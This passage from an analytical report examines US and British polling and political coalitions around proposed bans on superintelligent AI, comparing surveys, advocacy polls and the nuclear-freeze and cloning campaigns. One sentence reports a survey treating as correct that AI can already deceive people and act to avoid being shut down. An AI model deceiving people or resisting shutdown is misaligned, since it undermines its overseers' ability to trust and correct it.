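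These calculations cover only sampling error, and they treat web panels as random samples, which they are not. They do not account for the effect of question wording, which moved AIPI's results by much more than nine points.

### Is opinion dividing by party?

None of these pollsters has published results for the same question about a ban at two dates, so any trend has to be inferred from related questions. The best evidence for 2026 is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It reports surveys of 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Almost all of the respondents took part in both, which makes the comparison more reliable.

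The share of Democrats who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80%, and the share of Republicans rose from 53% to 58%. Both changes are within sampling error, and the gap between the parties stayed at a little over 20 points. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose much more, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll taken just after Trump's speech at the United Nations. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and published the results in October. They found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

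Annenberg and AP-NORC asked different questions, so the similar gaps don't prove that nothing changed between the surveys. But if Trump's remarks had persuaded most Republicans that AI fears were a hoax, AP-NORC should have found fewer of them worried about the speed of AI. Overall opinion also hardly moved. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view in February, and AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%.

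Signs of division are stronger over a longer period. By mid-2024, the conservative polling group America's New Majority Project had found that 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024 Democrats were more confident than Republicans in AI to act in the public interest, but by August 2026 Republicans were more confident. That fits the tracking survey in which Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support after Trump's election.

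| Question | Survey | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefer limits on rapid AI development | America's New Majority Project | By mid-2024 | 64% | 66% |
| Confident that AI acts in the public interest | Rutgers University | Late 2024 | 56% | 45% |
| Confident that AI acts in the public interest | Rutgers University | August 2026 | 44% | 56% |
| Want AI strictly regulated | Rutgers University | August 2026 | 62% | 57% |
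| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |

The gap between the parties depends partly on whether answering the question means judging one's own side. A Republican who says the government has done too little to regulate AI is criticising a Republican administration. The Rutgers question about strict regulation didn't require people to judge the administration, and the parties were only five points apart on it. Since 2024, the parties have probably moved apart more in how they feel about AI than in what they want the government to do.

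### Trump's approval and the parties' reputations

The gap between the parties is widest when a question mentions Trump. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September 2026, lists no sponsor. It found that 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI policy, compared with 15% of independents and 4% of Democrats.

That 36-point gap is small for a question about Trump, who divides the parties on almost everything. In the same survey, 77% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of his performance as president, a gap of 73 points. AI was a weak subject for him among Republicans, 42% of whom were unsure what they thought of his policy. Most respondents in both parties prioritised safety over innovation in AI, including 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats.

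Some polls suggest that AI is starting to help Democrats. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI among 1,074 likely voters polled on 16, 17 and 20 September. In the same poll, 64% wanted the government to regulate AI, up from 61% in March. But Rasmussen also had Democrats leading on national security at about the same time, so their advantage on AI may have been part of a general swing toward them before the midterms.

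Other pollsters found little or no advantage for either party on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. When AP-NORC let people reject both parties, 39% did, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. In an NBC News survey from late February and early March, 33% of registered voters considered both parties inadequate on AI (The Washington Times, 2026).

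*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans in the AP-NORC survey thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Roughly three in ten in each party chose neither. Many voters evidently did not yet see AI as either party's issue.

### Working with other countries

A worldwide ban would need a treaty, and the parties disagree more clearly about working with other countries. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Voters split almost evenly, 51% to 49%, but about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and about six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

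Wording matters here too, as Republicans seem more open to a specific agreement on safety than to coordination as a general principle. AIPI asked about working with other countries on "shared safety standards", compared this with agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and gave opponents' arguments, including the risk that China would carry on without restrictions. Among Republicans, 49% still supported the idea and 33% opposed it.

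The obvious argument against a ban is competition with China. America's New Majority Project found that the prospect of Chinese leadership in AI could soften support for restrictions, though rapid development remained a minority position. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development over rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The alternative offered was caution rather than a legal ban, so the result doesn't show that support for a ban would survive the same argument.

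### Polls from advocates

All three surveys on something like a ban came from organisations with a political position, and each found the most support for roughly what its sponsor or pollster might be expected to prefer. FLI wants a prohibition, and its poll found a majority against building superhuman AI under current conditions. Data for Progress, a progressive organisation, found majority support for a progressive bill. AIPI favours regulation, and mandatory standards drew the most support in every comparison in its survey.

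A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying the results, by choosing what to ask, and FLI and AIPI published enough detail for readers to see how. AIPI's survey is also hard to dismiss as propaganda for a ban, since respondents preferred standards to a ban by three to one.

Pew, AP-NORC and Annenberg, which have no stake in the proposals, all found that about two-thirds of adults think AI is moving too fast or that the government has done too little to regulate it. But none of their questions was about a ban on superintelligence. CBS News asked the closest question, and its headline finding was that Americans do not want to stop AI. There is therefore strong evidence that majorities in both parties support restrictions, but the evidence of majority support for prohibition comes mainly from questions asked by advocates.

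### How much respondents know

In Bryson Gillette's poll, the respondents who knew the most about AI were the most cautious, which bears on another objection, that people can't have a meaningful opinion about a technology they know little about. The poll asked 16 questions about what AI could already do. Only 24% of respondents answered at least 12 correctly, but 72% of this group gave one of the restrictive answers on superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers.

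The test partly measures exposure to the case for caution, so this result does not clearly show that learning about AI makes people more willing to restrict it. Two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and that it can already act to avoid being shut down. People who had read warnings about AI were more likely to know both.

People who described themselves as knowledgeable about AI leaned toward allowing its development. Of those who would let development of superhuman AI go ahead, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge, and 52% of people working in AI supported unrestricted development. Self-description is a poor measure of knowledge, since the Rutgers researchers found a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know. Workers in the industry also stand to gain from its growth.

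A lack of knowledge would matter most if it made opinions easy to change. Annenberg compared the same people's answers about four months apart. For AI's expected effect on the country, the correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone's position relative to others had stayed the same. Many people had fairly settled views, but many others shifted. In AIPI's survey, 19% of voters overall and 24% of independents could not choose between a ban and no regulation. A sustained campaign by party leaders would have many voters it could persuade, and nearly all the polling about a ban took place before any such campaign.

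## Why support crossed party lines

Voters in both parties were open to a ban before any party leader had campaigned against one. But that doesn't explain why Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the same demand, or why no Republican in Congress has followed Bannon. Seven explanations are plausible, and they lead to different predictions about who supports a ban and what happens when someone introduces it as a bill.

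### The five proposals side by side

| Proposal | Main demand | What supporters had to do | Support on the left | Support on the right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI's plan (October 2024) | Detailed twenty-year ban | Sign a milder British statement | 25 Labour MPs, every Green and Plaid Cymru MP | 3 Conservative MPs, about 17 Conservative peers |
| FLI's statement (October 2025) | One-sentence conditional ban | Sign | Rice, former Democratic legislators | Bannon, Glenn Beck, Johnnie Moore |
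| MIRI's agreement (November 2025) | Detailed treaty | Nothing | Praise for the book only | Praise for the book only |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | 33 principles, including a ban | Accept "the spirit" of the text | Unions, progressive groups | The October conservatives, one think tank |
| Sanders–Casar bill (September 2026) | Permanent ban, pause, new department | Sponsor it | Sanders and Casar | None |

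Support on the right fell as proposals required a greater commitment, but other things also changed between FLI's one-sentence statement and the Sanders–Casar bill. The text became long, both sponsors were progressives, the plan included a new federal department, and Trump began attacking fears about AI. Comparing five cases can't show which of seven explanations is right, so the timing of events, differences within each case, and experiments matter more.

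### Few cues from party leaders

People who know little about an issue often wait for their party's leaders to take a position. If that explains why people on both the left and the right signed FLI's statement, support on the right should have fallen once a leader the right trusted attacked the proposed prohibition.

Leaders had little reason to say anything in 2025, because AI was a minor issue for most voters. Even in January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked it 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had grown more than any other's over the previous year. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various policies better than Trump, AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers (24%), equally common among Democrats and Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues think early state bills on AI won votes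 from both parties partly because legislators had no established cues or settled coalitions to follow.

Partisan cues became clearer in 2026. When Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together in April to discuss the dangers of AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for inviting foreigners to tell the United States how to regulate it, according to the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft. In mid-September, Trump made the dispute personal, as Basu describes in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). His first posts about a hoax had not mentioned Democrats, but by 20 September he was calling the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax, as Stan reports in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (2026). That accusation was the clearest partisan cue so far.

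Not all Republicans followed Trump. Within days of the first posts, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). In polling after Trump's speech at the UN, most Republican voters still thought AI was developing too quickly. But only a few weeks had passed, and opinion on climate change took years to divide by party.

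Views of AI had slowly begun to divide by party. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found no party difference through 2025 in how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs to AI, but a 4.2-percentage-point gap by early 2026. In a poll that Axios (2026) published in May, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said they had become more positive about AI over the past year. Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of AI might be reassuring Republicans.

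The lack of cues probably explains why conservatives did not treat FLI's statement as a Democratic cause. It explains less about the Sanders–Casar bill, because no Republican joined the sponsors in the eleven days between the announcement of their plan and Trump's first hoax posts.

### Experiments on politicians' messages

A direct test would show people the same proposed ban but randomly vary which politician it was attributed to. Two large experiments tested parts of this, though neither involved a ban on superintelligence.

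*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested politicians' arguments without party labels. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and jobs from a fictitious politician, while a control group read no statement. Everyone then answered whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions.

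In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed those shares as follows:

| Statement | Wanting intervention | Willing to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3.0 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change |

The optimistic statement mainly moved pessimists, and the pessimistic one mainly moved optimists, so people's views ended up closer together. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. A follow-up survey of 2,991 people about two months later found no lasting effect on the policies respondents wanted.

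Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why politicians have hesitated to campaign on AI, since doing so wins them few active supporters. But the politician in the experiment was unnamed, so voters had no party to be loyal to. The experiment shows that arguments about AI don't automatically divide people, but it didn't test how voters would respond if the politician were Trump or Sanders.

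Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The survey included extra respondents in five Republican states and Michigan. Each respondent judged one candidate for Congress, who was randomly described as a Democrat or a Republican and randomly given one position on AI. Trump voters favoured Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters favoured Democrats who would do the same.

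The parties' voters disagreed more about other positions. In strongly Republican states, Republican candidates lost support, even among Trump voters, if they wanted federal law to stop states from regulating AI, which was the White House's position. Republican voters in Democratic states, however, favoured candidates who held that position. Toscano and Stone warn that some scepticism is due when people say they would change their vote. The question also gave only the candidate's party and position, so respondents may not have known they were disagreeing with Trump.

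Ordinary surveys can't settle the matter either. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and of the Greens in Germany supported all four kinds of AI moderation in the survey, including measures for safety and against bias, more than others did. The study links this to signals from party leaders, but the leaders might equally have been following their voters.

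### Distrust of AI companies

Populists on the left and right suspect that a few very rich people are remaking society without permission. If that suspicion drives support for a ban, supporters should come mainly from each side's populist wing, and attacks on AI companies should appeal to them more than arguments about alignment.

Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* presents Casar and Bannon as the faces of left-wing and right-wing populism and finds that both want federal regulation of AI. In February 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* described candidates in both parties campaigning on AI as a fight over jobs and corporate power. In The Blaze, the conservative outlet that Beck founded, a policy writer who had spent years opposing Sanders's health care and climate plans found it "almost jarring" to read Sanders on AI and agree with him. The writer's distrust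 of technology companies came from fighting what conservatives regard as online censorship.

Populism explains support in Britain poorly, since no MP elected for Reform UK, the populist right-wing party, signed ControlAI's statement. Several endorsers of MIRI's book were not obvious populists either.

Distrust of the companies can also make people less worried about superintelligence. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that Republicans in Congress distrusted the largest AI companies and dismissed their apocalyptic warnings as a money grab. For a legislator who thinks the companies are exaggerating to make money, the warnings are a reason to investigate the companies rather than to ban superintelligence.

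Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the same problem among voters. In July and August, the research firm held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a description of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Both liberals and conservatives then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect precisely. Still, the result suggests that conservatives may respond better to an incident than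 to a warning from an AI executive.

Shared populism doesn't have to lead to a ban. In June 2026, Trump described a possible partnership that would let Americans benefit from the success of AI. When reporters pointed out that Sanders had proposed public ownership in AI companies, Trump replied that the economic views of his voters and Sanders's voters "aren't that far apart" (Fortune, 2026). A government with a stake in AI companies would have a financial reason to want them to grow.

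### The division among Republicans

Republicans are divided between populists, many of them in state politics, and a White House with close links to the AI industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that influential presidential advisers with ties to technology companies want to press ahead with AI without limits, and that a large campaign fund from the industry supports them. Meanwhile, dozens of cities and counties and about a dozen states were considering pauses on data centres, and Republicans led some of those efforts.

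Conflicts between the White House and Republican states show the same division. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis failed to pass an AI "bill of rights" in Florida, and that the administration told Utah Republicans it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, the critic of FLI's statement, told POLITICO that Republican voters mostly rejected the idea that no regulation was best. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that Trump's executive order against state AI laws defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states and muddled the parties' positions.

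The division among Republicans makes Bannon's signature much less surprising, because he could oppose the White House without siding with the Democrats. But DeSantis and the Utah legislators resisted the White House because they wanted safeguards, so their resistance is weak evidence of support for a ban.

### The division among Democrats

Democrats disagree more about how far to regulate AI than about whether to regulate it. In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control, and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). The candidates wanted to benefit from public anger about AI but would not go as far as Sanders.

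They also disagree about China. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) notes that Sanders's wish to work with China broke with the view, common in both parties, that AI is a race between the two countries. A Democrat who holds that view has the same reason to oppose a halt as Speaker Mike Johnson. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, published after Sanders introduced his data centre bill in March, predicted that a broad coalition of AI sceptics would be hard to assemble.

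Some Democrats also see AI as an issue that could help them beat Republicans, which could end cross-party support. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes a Blue Rose survey as a party messaging document, because its final slide identifies the rhetoric about AI that most "increases support for Democrats". ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects to the survey's message as well as its method. But if it describes the slide accurately, Democratic strategists were already testing AI as a campaign issue. Sanders, by contrast, said at the assembly in Washington that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue, according to Curi.

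Jacobson and colleagues describe a similar change in the states, where agreement between the parties became harder as AI got tied to subjects already associated with one party and as lobbyists became better organised. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects something similar nationally, arguing that once voters care strongly about some effect of AI, the politics of AI become volatile and detached from the merits of any particular policy.

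### Objections to replacing people

Some supporters object to building a replacement for human beings even if engineers could make it safe. A religious conservative might think building one usurps God's role, while a secular progressive might think it degrades human work and relationships. If this objection explains the cross-party support, churches and humanists should be prominent among the supporters, and they should prefer a permanent ban to a conditional one.

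Moral and religious feelings are prominent. Moore called smarter-than-human machines immoral and unnecessary when he signed FLI's statement, and the declaration devotes a whole part to protecting human experience. Trump encountered the same feelings in September, when he asked his followers to vote on a new name for AI. Some religious supporters objected to an option that used the word "supreme", and he moved to correct the poll the next day, according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026).

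Unease of this kind is also common among the public. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults conducted in October 2025, shortly before FLI published its statement. Of those surveyed, 64% expected AI to make it too hard to tell what is human and what is not, and 59% expected it to cross boundaries that people should not cross. Nearly equal shares of Republicans (84%) and Democrats (85%) saw at least some risk to society. However, only 29% agreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI, while 46% disagreed, so most people who felt uneasy were evidently not opposed in principle to creating it.

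Toscano and Stone tested moral arguments more directly by showing respondents quotations without the speakers' names. Sixty percent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to cultivate "moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man. The investor Marc Andreessen's argument that developing AI is a moral obligation was the least popular, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Because respondents did not know who was speaking, party loyalty can't explain the differences. But the Pope asked developers to take more care, and someone can agree with him and still want them to continue developing AI.

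Calling AI "dehumanizing" appeals to liberals as well as conservatives. Engagious found that this message worked much better than claiming AI makes people dumber, and that it worked slightly better with liberals than with conservatives.

The Sanders–Casar bill is a problem for this explanation because no prominent religious conservative appears to have endorsed it, even though it offered the permanent ban that a moral objector should want. Moral objections help explain why people like Moore signed FLI's statement, but they have not been enough to win the religious right's support for a progressive bill.

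### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept the same outcome without agreeing on why. Two judges with different theories of free speech, for example, can agree that a particular march should go ahead. He also describes agreements where people share a general principle but disagree about what it requires in practice.

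The signatories of FLI's statement had different reasons for signing and different prohibitions in mind. If this is why the statement drew support across party lines, that support should split once someone specifies the details of the prohibition.

Support largely crossed party lines, though supporters disagreed on policy. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the declaration but did not endorse the Sanders–Casar bill, and Sanders and Bannon wanted nearly opposite policies on China. A writer for The Blaze made a similar point in the heading "Different policies, same fears".

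The declaration attracted support from hundreds of organisations even though it is much longer than FLI's sentence. It gave each group a few principles it cared about and asked only for agreement with the spirit of the whole. Length therefore seems to matter less than whether supporters have to accept every part. MIRI's agreement would be a good test of this, since each of its rules depends on the others, but MIRI did not ask anyone to sign it.

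Message tests suggest why a coalition needs several reasons for supporting a prohibition. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In Engagious's first round, participants supported six proposed safeguards whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaign that required supporters to believe superintelligence could cause human extinction would probably have lost many of them on both the left and the right.

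### Whom the organisers invited

A list of signatories partly reflects whom the organisers asked. FLI wanted a politically mixed list and opened its press release by highlighting the mix. If recruitment explains the cross-party support, support should be less evenly split between the parties where nobody selected the supporters for political balance.

FLI chose the guests for its New Orleans meeting and got one of the most mixed coalitions in American politics. ControlAI's British campaign, a rough comparison, does not appear to have picked legislators for balance, and its signatories in the Commons leaned heavily left. The Sanders–Casar bill had two sponsors, both progressive.

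In April 2026, Max Tegmark told Axios that a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" had emerged over the previous five months. He was partly describing his own work, since participants in the New Orleans meeting said he had invited them.

Recruitment can't fully explain the cross-party support, because organisers can only recruit people who are willing. Bannon was warning his audience about AI before he signed. Pollsters, who don't choose respondents for their views on AI, also found support for restrictions in both parties. The lists look so evenly balanced because of the organisers' choices, which is a good reason not to treat that balance as a measure of opinion.

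### What a signature cost

People could sign FLI's statement without creating an agency, spending money or casting a vote. If support crossed party lines because signing required so little, people who don't face elections should be the most willing to sign, and support should fall when the same demand becomes a bill.

Both predictions fit the American cases. No serving member of Congress is known to have signed FLI's statement, and nobody from either party is known to have joined Sanders and Casar as a sponsor. The drawbacks of supporting a prohibition therefore probably deterred Democrats as well as Republicans.

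Support can shrink sharply when acting on it takes even a little effort. In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of all respondents said they intended to sign a petition about jobs and automation. When they were given a link at the end of the survey, only about 3% of the sample signed, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. There is little reason to think people would be more likely to follow through on opposing superintelligence.

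British legislators are only a partial exception, because the ControlAI statement that many of them signed while in office did not call for a ban.

Most signatories lost almost nothing by signing, which is the simplest explanation for the difference between the public figures who signed and the legislators who did not. Bannon was an exception, because he publicly opposed the AI policy of an administration that most of his audience supports and may have lost some influence by doing so.

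### A ban or a bureaucracy

Conservatives who dislike regulators might prefer a simple prohibition to a licensing system, because a licence gives officials continuing power over a company. If so, Republicans should find FLI's sentence more attractive than detailed safety rules, and the new department in the Sanders–Casar bill should have put them off.

Some evidence supports the first step of this argument. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties' concerns had converged but their views on regulation still differed. This suggests that many Republicans object to government action more than they doubt the danger. Conservatives in Engagious's groups mistrusted bureaucracy and accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". One liberal woman shared this mistrust, asking, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

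But none of the six measures Engagious tested was a ban. One was testing by the Department of Energy, the approach Hawley chose for his own bill. Conservatives can evidently accept a regulator when it is an existing department with a limited job. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between mandatory standards and a broad ban, Republicans preferred standards by at least as wide a margin as Democrats did, which also counts against this explanation.

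A ban would still require a bureaucracy to define and enforce it. The simplicity of a ban may have helped it attract signatures, but this explanation has the least evidence of the seven.

### The nuclear freeze and human cloning

Two earlier campaigns also began with bipartisan support for a short demand to stop a dangerous technology, and both reached a vote in Congress.

The nuclear freeze movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In March 1982, Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Senator Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution. That November, voters in eight states approved freeze measures. Ronald Reagan opposed a freeze and suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement.

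Support in Congress survived his attack but became more partisan. The House rejected a freeze in August 1982 by 204 votes to 202, then passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149. Of those who voted in 1983, about 84% of Democrats (218) and 36% of Republicans (60) supported the resolution. The Republican-controlled Senate blocked the freeze that October by 58 to 40. The House resolution only asked the president to negotiate. It did not stop any weapons programme, and within weeks the House voted to release money for the new MX missile.

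The coalition against human cloning was more like FLI's. Religious conservatives objected to creating and destroying embryos, while some progressives feared that companies would turn human life into a product. In 2002, Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing critic of biotechnology, rallied progressives behind a ban that conservatives also wanted. Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloning to produce a baby.

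Members of Congress agreed on banning human cloning for reproduction but disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. A bill from Dave Weldon, a Republican, and Bart Stupak, a Democrat, to ban both passed the House in July 2001 by 265 to 162. It won the votes of 200 Republicans but only 63 Democrats, about 31% of the Democrats who voted. Another bipartisan group of senators wanted to ban cloning for reproduction and allow it for research. Neither side could get 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress never passed a federal ban on human cloning.

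A ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way if legislators agree that nobody should build an uncontrollable machine but disagree about which research to allow along the way. But in both earlier campaigns, roughly a third of the less supportive party still voted for the proposal in the House, even though the party's leaders or most of its members opposed it. The freeze had a Republican sponsor in the Senate from the start, and the cloning ban had a Democratic sponsor in the House. Sanders and Casar's proposal has no Republican sponsor and has not come to a vote.
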